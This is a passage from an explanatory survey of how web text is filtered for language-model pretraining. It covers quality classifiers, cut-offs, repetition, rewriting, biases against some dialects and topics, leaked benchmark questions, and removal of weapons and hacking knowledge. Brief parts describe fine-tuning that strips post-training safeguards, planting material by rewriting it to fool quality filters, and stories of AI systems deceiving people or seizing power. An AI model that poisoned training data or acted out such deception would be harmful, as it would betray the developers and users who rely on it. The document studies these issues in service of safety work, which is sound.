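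The two studies reached opposite results because Fang and colleagues fixed the amount of training and stopped at ten passes, while Mohri and colleagues fixed the pool and put no limit on training. Mohri and colleagues' strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them some 700 times. They also relied mainly on loss, whereas Fang and colleagues used benchmark scores.

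The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text also grows quickly with the size of the pool. With a pool of 670 million tokens, a model of 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the raw text to do better than on text cleaned with standard rules. It needed about three passes with a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool, a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, and predict that raw text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, so filtering is still worthwhile at present compute budgets even if the prediction is right.

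### Larger models and looser cut-offs

Repetition may not be the only reason to keep more text as training grows. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found that the best cut-off loosened with scale even when no run had to repeat its data. They scored pages by similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nvidia's dataset. Their results fit the formula

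best retention fraction (in %) = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations in training, roughly six per parameter per token. A tenfold increase in C multiplies the best fraction by about 1.8. The formula gives 4% at 10^20 operations, 13% at 10^22 and 22% at 10^23. Of the four fractions they tried, 3% was best up to about 10^21 operations and 10% was best around 10^22. Their prediction that 30% would be best at 10^23 is an extrapolation. When they kept the model the same size and only trained it for longer, the best fraction rose much more slowly, so model size seems to matter more than the length of training.

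Nait Saada and colleagues ran similar tests with reference-set classifiers and saw no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect that extrapolation explains the difference. Scale may also explain it. The largest model they list has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 9 × 10^20 operations to train on 120 billion tokens. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, keeping 3% should still be best with that much compute, so Nait Saada and colleagues may have stopped before any trend could appear.

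The formula would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, far below the 10^30 that Mohri and colleagues predict. But Nvidia had already removed duplicates and rewritten many pages in the dataset that Mizrahi and colleagues used, while Mohri and colleagues started from raw web text. Mizrahi and colleagues also warn that a different curve may fit better as the fraction approaches 100%.

### Sampling by quality band

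With a hard cut-off, a page just above the line counts the same as the best page in the pool. Developers can instead divide the pool into quality bands and include more copies of pages from the better bands. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models and data, did this for a pretraining set of 5.9 trillion tokens.

The team first removed duplicates, which reduced its web text from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It then sorted the documents into 24 topics, scored them with a classifier modelled on DCLM's, and split each topic into 20 bands by score. For each topic, a curve sets the number of copies of each band. In the team's illustration, the bottom 40% of the text gets no copies and the top 5% gets seven, the maximum the team allowed after testing. The area under the curve is the average number of copies, so the team could choose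 a curve that supplied exactly the number of tokens it wanted from that topic.

Repeating the best pages leaves less room for weaker ones. A developer who wants 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion could use a hard cut-off and keep the top quarter. If the developer instead includes the top 5% three times, those copies take up 150 billion tokens, leaving room for only the next 10% of the pool. The Olmo team reports that mixtures of this kind work better than using the top quarter once.

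Whether it helps to include multiple copies of a page depends on how much good text is available. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens selected from DCLM's 3.8 trillion. Using a single copy of each top-ranked page gave the best average score, 46.1%, against 44.4% for a random sample. They then repeated the experiment with only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them duplicates. The best method allowed up to five copies of a page, with higher-scoring pages getting more copies, and scored 41.2%, against 40.4% for using as many different pages as possible.

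The same experiments may explain why removing more duplicates made FineWeb worse. In DCLM's data, pages with many copies tend to be better than average. Fang and colleagues kept one copy of each page that had at least seven and discarded everything else. This removed over 96% of the documents, but the remaining data still scored 45.8%, compared with 41.7% for a random sample taken after thorough deduplication. Deduplication discards the copy counts, which carry information about quality. The Olmo team used classifier scores to decide which repeats to put back.

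### Rewriting pages

Su and colleagues argue that discarding 90% of the data works for short training runs but not for runs of 13 to 15 trillion tokens, the amount Google and Meta have used to train open models. Runs that long would repeat the remaining pages many times, and a single classifier misses much of the good text. Hand-written rules also remove some good text. In Nvidia's tests, they removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Nvidia therefore combined classifiers, exempted high-scoring pages from the rules, and used a language model to rewrite both high- and low-quality pages.

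A model with 12 billion parameters rewrote 403 billion tokens of the weakest pages in the style of Wikipedia, producing 336 billion tokens. The rewriting was meant to remove errors and clutter while preserving the information. The same model turned 451 billion tokens of the best pages into about 1.5 trillion tokens in five forms, including questions with answers, condensed passages and lists of facts. A long training run could then use new wordings of good material instead of exact repeats. The finished dataset has 4.4 trillion distinct original tokens and 1.9 trillion rewritten ones.

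Nvidia compared datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. In every run, the same mixture of code, books, papers and other non-web sources made up 27% of the text.

| Web data | MMLU | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 59.0% | 60.1% |

The full dataset performed as well as DCLM's and had about four times as much distinct original text. But a run of 1 trillion tokens is too short to show whether the extra text helps when data would otherwise run out. As evidence that it does, Nvidia cites a model it trained on 15 trillion tokens, which scored 70.3% on MMLU against 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The average gain over ten tasks was only half a point. Nvidia's model took less than half its tokens from Nemotron-CC, and the two companies' other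 data and methods differed, so this comparison is weak evidence about how much web text to keep.

The Olmo team tested Nvidia's rewritten text by giving a partly trained model a short extra round of training on each of five types. The question-and-answer pairs raised scores on two groups of tasks by 1.5 and 1.9 points compared with the best 5% of natural web pages, but made no difference on science questions. The other four types did worse than natural text.

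Rewriting looks more promising for mathematics. The Olmo team had a model rewrite web pages that were already among the best mathematical text available. Training on the rewritten pages raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 27.4 points. That gain is measured against the same model before the extra training, so it includes the benefit of training on more mathematics of any kind.

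### Choosing a cut-off with small models

Developers can't test every cut-off on a full-sized model, so they train small proxy models on each option. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, compared several ways of adapting English filter settings to other languages. One method removed the same share of text as in English, and another removed the worst tenth of a reference sample. For each method and group of filters, the researchers trained one model in each of nine test languages, skipping combinations that removed more than 75% of the data.

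The Olmo team used proxy models with 30 million parameters to choose its mixture of topics and sources. It trained about five times as many models as there were categories, each on 3 billion tokens of a different random mixture. The team then fitted equations to predict performance from the proportions and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result. When it tested the chosen web mixture on models with 1 billion parameters, scores improved on 41 of 54 tasks.

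Because models this small mostly guess on multiple-choice questions, the team measured the probability p that a model gave to the correct answer. They expressed it in bits per byte, which is −log₂ p divided by the answer's length in bytes. This number falls as a model improves, even while the model still picks the wrong option. The team also dropped benchmarks whose scores fluctuated too much between checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive points in training.

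Correlations of about 0.9 in *DataComp-LM*, the starting point for Fang and colleagues, suggest that small trials rank datasets fairly reliably when each run uses fresh text. Small trials are less reliable for choosing what fraction of the text to keep. In the experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues, keeping the top 3% would have looked best in a trial at 10^20 operations but was already too strict at 10^22. A developer can reduce this risk by running trials at several sizes and following the trend.

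Small samples also understate duplication. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a filtered dataset, but 83% of one built the same way from 20 times as many web files. A trial on a small random sample may therefore repeat almost no text, while the full run repeats a great deal. They suggest sampling whole groups of duplicates, so that the trial repeats text about as often as the full run will.

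### What filtering saves in computation

Researchers often express the value of better data as a compute multiplier. A dataset with a multiplier of 2 produces the same score with half the computation. The multiplier of 6.6 suggested by the near-tie between DCLM's model and Llama 3 8B is a poor estimate of how much computation filtering saves. Meta also filtered its data, and it used more computation mostly because it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with the DCLM team's 2.6 trillion. Scores rise slowly late in a long training run, so a much shorter run can reach a similar score even without better data.

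Mizrahi and colleagues made a more controlled estimate by training more than 500 models that differed in data, size and length of training. On DCLM's pool, their selection method had a multiplier of 4.7 over no classifier and 1.8 over DCLM's classifier, which implies a multiplier of about 2.6 for DCLM's classifier over no classifier. These figures exclude the contribution of the hand-written rules that had already filtered the pool.

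The savings varied by task. On Nvidia's pool, the multiplier over unfiltered data was 10.4 for the easier ARC science questions, 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular pages.

Part of the 4.7 multiplier also comes from selecting pages that resemble the test questions. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, averaged 63.3% on ten benchmarks without a classifier, 64.8% with DCLM's classifier and 66.5% when the selection targeted those ten benchmarks. When the selection targeted 39 other benchmarks, the average was 65.0%, almost the same as with DCLM's classifier. The multiplier of 2.6 is therefore a better estimate of how much a general-purpose classifier saves, although the DCLM team also used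 benchmark scores to choose its reference set.

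## What quality classifiers measure and what they miss

Every cut-off relies on the classifier's score, which developers usually call quality. A reference-set classifier's score estimates only how much more common a kind of page is among the chosen examples than on the ordinary web. This helps to explain some puzzling experimental results and why classifiers drop certain kinds of good text.

### Why the score is a ratio

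Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability that a random document from the reference set is x, and let p_LQ(x) be the same probability for the pool. (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the reference set is

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Nait Saada and colleagues point out that an ideal classifier would give each page this score. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives s = r / (r + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). The score rises whenever r rises, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. A page that is rare in the reference set can therefore rank highly if it is much rarer in the pool.

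Take two invented pages about bread, a chatty recipe post and a note on the chemistry of gluten. Suppose pages like them occur at these rates:

| Page | Per million in reference set | Per million in pool | Ratio r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe post | 800 | 400 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Chemistry note | 300 | 30 | 10 | 0.91 |

The classifier puts the chemistry note first because the web is full of recipe posts. Ranking pages only by how typical they are of the reference set would put the recipe first.

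If a filter keeps every page whose ratio r(x) is at least τ, each kept page appears in proportion to p_LQ(x), which equals p_HQ(x) / r(x). The filtered dataset is therefore a reweighted reference set, where a page's weight is zero if its ratio is below τ and proportional to 1/r(x) otherwise. With τ at 5, the filter removes all recipe posts, even though the reference set has more of them than chemistry notes.

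### The reference-set paradox

Real classifiers only approximate the ideal, so Nait Saada and colleagues tested some. They filtered text from RedPajama-V2, an open web dataset, using five reference sets, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered text. The reference sets were DCLM's mixture; a collection of mathematical web pages; ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC science questions; OpenOrca, which contains instructions with model-written answers; and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich documents.

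Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, though it dipped at the strictest settings with the mathematical reference set. The models' loss on the reference set kept falling only when that set was ARC-Easy. For the other four sets, the loss fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. If stricter filtering selected text more like the reference set, the loss should have kept falling for all five sets.

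In theory, this loss is the sum of the reference set's entropy, or unpredictability, which is fixed, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the training text's distribution is from that of the reference set. A rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering moves the data away from the reference set. This assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, which a model this small has not.

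The researchers attribute the U-shape to the classifier filtering the reference set too. They divided KnowledgePile into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top band and rose sharply on the bottom band, and averaging the ten bands gives the U-shape. The top band was also more useful, since further training on it improved the ARC-Easy accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

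A comparison with importance sampling supports this account. Importance sampling selects pages so that their distribution matches that of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, it gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse benchmark accuracy. It gave better accuracy than the classifier only when the reference set was the benchmark itself.

Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered web text can be better for training than the reference set, even when the reference set is large. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool as a new reference set, which was big enough to train on without repetition. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% of the pool, as ranked by a classifier built from the new set, reached 53.8%. But the new reference set was itself taken from a web crawl rather than hand-picked,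 and it was selected much less strictly than the top 1%, so the experiment does not show that filtered web text would beat an equally large supply of carefully chosen writing.

### Data-conditioning

If a score measures quality in a general sense, high-scoring text might be expected to be better training material even for predicting low-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues call this property data-conditioning. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if

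loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

with the same amount of training in both cases. Perfect training would rule out any advantage for clean text, because a model trained on dirty text would already predict it as well as possible. Real training is imperfect, so text that is easier to learn from can come out ahead.

The researchers first tested datasets whose quality they controlled by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of the documents. Training on data with fewer shuffled documents mostly improved predictions on data with more of them, although training on entirely unshuffled text was an exception. When they divided the web pool into bands using a classifier built on OpenOrca, this pattern disappeared. Bands with average scores were better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, so training on average pages prepared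 a model for the top pages better than training on the top pages themselves.

They conclude that the classifier's score mostly reflects style and subject. Even well-written text in one style teaches a model only a limited amount about another, and the average bands may have benefited from their greater variety. A classifier that fails this test can still be useful, since developers want capable models rather than models that predict junk well. But a high score shows suitability for certain purposes rather than general quality.

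The score partly reflects accidental features of the training data, such as document length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier built on it learned to favour short pages. Changing the mix of document lengths in the reference set alone did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the negative examples.

### Wikipedia style

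Distilled graders, which learn from an LLM's grades instead of a reference set, are also sensitive to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model with 72 billion parameters to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, and instructed it to keep the information unchanged. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia.

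After rewriting, FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and Nvidia's two averages rose by about 0.4. At the usual cut-off of 3, FineWeb-Edu's classifier rejected the original but accepted the rewritten version for about 7% of the pages, according to the paper's abstract, or 6%, according to its detailed results. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text. The average score rose in all 26 subject categories the researchers tested.

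Some of the rewritten pages may have deserved their higher scores, because rewriting can remove errors and clutter, as Nvidia intended with Nemotron-CC. However, the model had instructions not to add information, so rewriting should not have given a page anything worth learning if it had nothing before. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that people who want to plant material in training data could raise its scores the same way.

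Part of the problem comes from the LLM whose grades the classifier learned to predict. The researchers asked students to grade 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students per page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a model similar to the one that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers had selected pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

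### Leaked benchmark questions

Some web pages contain benchmark questions with their answers, and a filter that favours clear questions and answers can increase these pages' share of the data it keeps. In *GAPERON*, a report on a set of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by mixing 35 short documents, each containing a benchmark question and its answer, with 99,965 pages from FineWeb. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They then used four classifiers to rank all 100,000 documents.

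DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of the pool. Keeping only that 5% would make leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data as in the pool. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on an LLM's judgements of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, gave the questions no clear advantage.

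They also searched the training data of OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, two generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They found exact matches for 1% of MMLU questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's data, which included DCLM's dataset. Some matches were harmless, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the search missed leaked questions whose formatting had been changed.

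How much the leaks raise scores is less clear. OLMo-2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched MMLU questions than on the rest, but one of the GAPERON models, trained on different data, had the same gap. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into both datasets. The best evidence that leaks inflate measured gains comes from Messmer and colleagues, who found that removing pages that overlapped with benchmarks more than halved the English gain on MMLU.

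### Topics and formats

A classifier can raise benchmark scores by choosing better pages on each subject or more pages on subjects that the benchmarks cover. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, separated these effects. They trained small models to sort web pages into 24 topics, such as health or games, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They then measured the mix of topics and formats in the text each classifier kept.

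Models trained on random pages, drawn in the same category proportions as a classifier's selection, show how much the mixture alone contributed. These models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 29 billion tokens. Average accuracy across nine tests was 51.6% without a classifier and 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's. Models trained on random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mixture reached 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain. Random pages in DCLM's mixture recovered only 35% of the gain from DCLM's classifier, so that gain depends much more on which pages the classifier picks within each category.

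The best mixture also depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues found that far more science, history and health content raised MMLU scores, while tutorials and pages about the home, hobbies and fashion raised HellaSwag scores. FineWeb-Edu's mixture resembles the one that suits MMLU. A developer who calls FineWeb-Edu's selections high quality is therefore partly expressing a preference for academic subjects.

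### Whose writing the filters drop

By favouring some subjects and styles, a classifier also affects whose writing is kept. The first detailed study of this effect, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, ran a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter over 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, those about the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points.

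*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves on an "about" page. It found that some reference-set classifiers acted as topic filters, removing the pages of some occupations more often than others. Hand-written rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites but 16% from counsellors', apparently because picture-heavy pages contain little text. The same rules removed about 31% of English pages from sites in eastern Asia, compared with 26% from northern Europe.

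*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier trained on tweets to look for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, in 12 open datasets. It made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-V2, about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The researchers also scored matched samples with 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. Thirteen were more likely to remove text labelled as African American Language than text labelled as White Mainstream English.

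The labels are unreliable, however. Native speakers checked texts from C4, another web dataset, and found features of African American Language in only 23% of those that the classifier had labelled with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of musicians. The comparison of 16 filters used texts with at least 80% confidence, so the filters may have been removing keyword lists as well as dialect. The roughly thirtyfold drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu probably reflects some real loss of dialect, but the size of that loss is uncertain.

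There is less evidence about region. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) uses web addresses to assign a country or territory to 7.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, about a quarter of the total. Researchers could use these labels to compare the regions represented before and after filtering, although a web address is weak evidence of where an author lives.

Studies of harm filters, which target abusive or sexual text rather than poor writing, have found related problems. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. A blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged, but the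 researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this figure may not apply to flagged text in general.

A page's language can distort its quality score. DCLM's classifier was trained on English, yet *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that its median score was 0.289 for websites in other languages and 0.001 for English ones. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored the two groups almost equally. DCLM's bias does little harm when a developer removes other languages first, but on a multilingual pool its classifier would keep many non-English pages because of their language rather than their quality.

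Even a classifier that works equally well in every language may need different cut-offs for different languages. *propella-1* (2026) compared German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish pages in FineWeb2 and found large differences between languages in how commercial and informative the pages were. A single cut-off could therefore be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

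### Better models despite the bias

Experiments by Wettig and colleagues show that filtered text still produces better models on most tests, even though the scores are biased. The researchers also tested a correction that first sets the share of each topic and format, then uses the quality classifier to pick the highest-scoring pages within each category. To choose the shares, they trained 512 small models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on different mixtures of formats. They used the results to predict which shares would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag. PIQA, in the table, tests common sense about physical tasks.

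| Selection method | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 30.3% | 57.5% | 71.3% | 51.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 34.3% | 56.0% | 69.9% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier, chosen mixture | 34.2% | 62.5% | 73.3% | 56.2% |
| DCLM's classifier | 33.4% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 55.1% |
| DCLM's classifier, chosen mixture | 33.8% | 63.1% | 74.3% | 56.1% |

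Without the correction, both classifiers raised the average score but lowered the PIQA score, and FineWeb-Edu's also lowered the HellaSwag score. Both made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. With the correction, HellaSwag and PIQA scores rose above the unfiltered baseline. Some of the improvement comes from tuning the mixture to two of the nine tests. On the other seven, the correction raised the average score by 1.6 points for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.7 for DCLM's.

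Choosing pages with a classifier also helps in ways that the mix of subjects and formats doesn't explain. Models trained on random pages in the chosen mixture averaged 54.6%, about 1.5 points less than models trained on pages that either classifier had picked in the same mixture.

Another possible correction is to change what the grader looks for. Godey and colleagues compared four English datasets by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens of each. The top 10% of data, as ranked by their general-quality classifier, did about as well as FineWeb-Edu on five tests, without the same tendency to collect benchmark questions. An LLM judge rated their full-sized models' text as more fluent than that of comparable models, but their benchmark scores were weak. They think the choice of data explains most of this, though they acknowledge that their training methods may have contributed.

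In languages other than English, training a filter on text in the target language has improved results. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that a Romanian educational filter improved results over unfiltered text on every benchmark considered. It also outperformed an existing multilingual filter.

There is less evidence for corrections for dialect. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of African American Language in choosing sources and filters. Most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online, so loosening a filter would not add many more. Deas and colleagues did not train models on a corrected dataset, so the benefit to speakers is unknown.

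## Filtering out dangerous text

Developers can use the same kind of classifier to remove text that would teach a model something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. In this case, they remove the pages with high scores instead of keeping them. A quality filter can discard many good pages because similar ones remain, but a safety filter must find nearly all the hazardous pages, even though they are very rare.

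### From keywords to removal

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They started from research papers chosen by the makers of WMDP, a public benchmark. WMDP's questions cover knowledge related to weapons but are meant to be harmless themselves. The filter works as follows:

1. **Keywords.** A language model lists technical terms from the papers that rarely appear in ordinary text. A program then searches every page for them and keeps any page with fewer than two. About 92% of pages pass at this stage, at almost no cost.
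2. **Classifier.** A classifier scores each remaining page for hazardous material, and the developer removes pages above a chosen threshold before pretraining.

Because the example papers were all scientific writing, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite them as lectures, articles and exams, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

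### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose that 0.1% of pages are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of them, which is its recall, and wrongly removes 1% of harmless pages, which is its false alarm rate. In a pool of 1 million pages, the results are:

| | Hazardous pages | Harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Removed | 950 | 9,990 |
| Kept | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 removed pages, or about 9%, are hazardous. In general, if p is the hazardous share of the pool, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the hazardous share of removed pages is

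p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

With the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half the removed pages were hazardous.

Using two stages reduces false alarms. Suppose the keyword search flags 98% of hazardous pages and 8% of harmless ones, and the classifier then removes 97% of the flagged hazardous pages and 5% of the flagged harmless ones. Recall is still 95%, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.4%, and about 19% of removed pages are hazardous.

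Losing 1% of harmless pages matters mainly because false alarms cluster in subjects close to the target. If 20,000 of the million pages covered ordinary biology and nine in ten false alarms fell among them, the single-stage filter would remove 45% of the biology pages. The model might then know less about vaccines or crop diseases.

### Deep Ignorance

To measure the filter's effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final stage with more specialised text. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9% of those in the final stage.

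Always choosing the longest of the four options in WMDP's biology questions scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

| Filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
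|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, plus classifier in final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because the options contain clues. General ability barely changed. The averages in the last two rows are higher mostly because of a test of predicting the final word of a passage. Removing biology text should not improve that skill, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

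The stronger result is that filtered models are harder to tamper with. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on text of their choice. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the filtered models resisted better than models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless text, but this fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models.

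The team also tried planting false information by mixing altered versions of the hazardous papers into the final stage. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' WMDP scores.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic tested a broader filter, for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

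The researchers then tried using the small model to flag pages and Sonnet to check them. Surprisingly, a language model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differed too much from the model-written test documents. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor substitute for training a language model on the filtered data.

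The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues ran ablations on equal numbers of documents, and filtering at their chosen threshold lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology.

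The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much knowledge a frontier model would lose through filtering. Chen and colleagues also did not establish whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

### Removing tokens instead of pages

A token-level filter can remove a single sentence about a toxic mould from a page on a baking website and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

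A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, medical tokens stayed in the language model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaced each medical token in the input. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole pages.

Both methods became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For page filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering reduced scores on two sets of medical exam questions to about the level of guessing and slightly reduced performance in biology.

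A model trained without text on a dangerous subject might fail to recognise requests it should refuse. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The token-filtered model, trained with placeholders, refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The page-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

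### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied data removal to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in the mid-training data, a specialised set used after the main pretraining. It removed both but kept general coding tasks.

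Moonshot then measured how often each version could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek. Removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, although it doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

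One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. Another is that the removal probably came too late to affect what K3 had learned in its main pretraining, since Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights for a model better at hacking than any existing one, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the standard is relative, so it would allow open models to become more dangerous whenever closed ones do.

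### Text about misbehaving AI

Developers can also filter out text that might influence how a model behaves. The web contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

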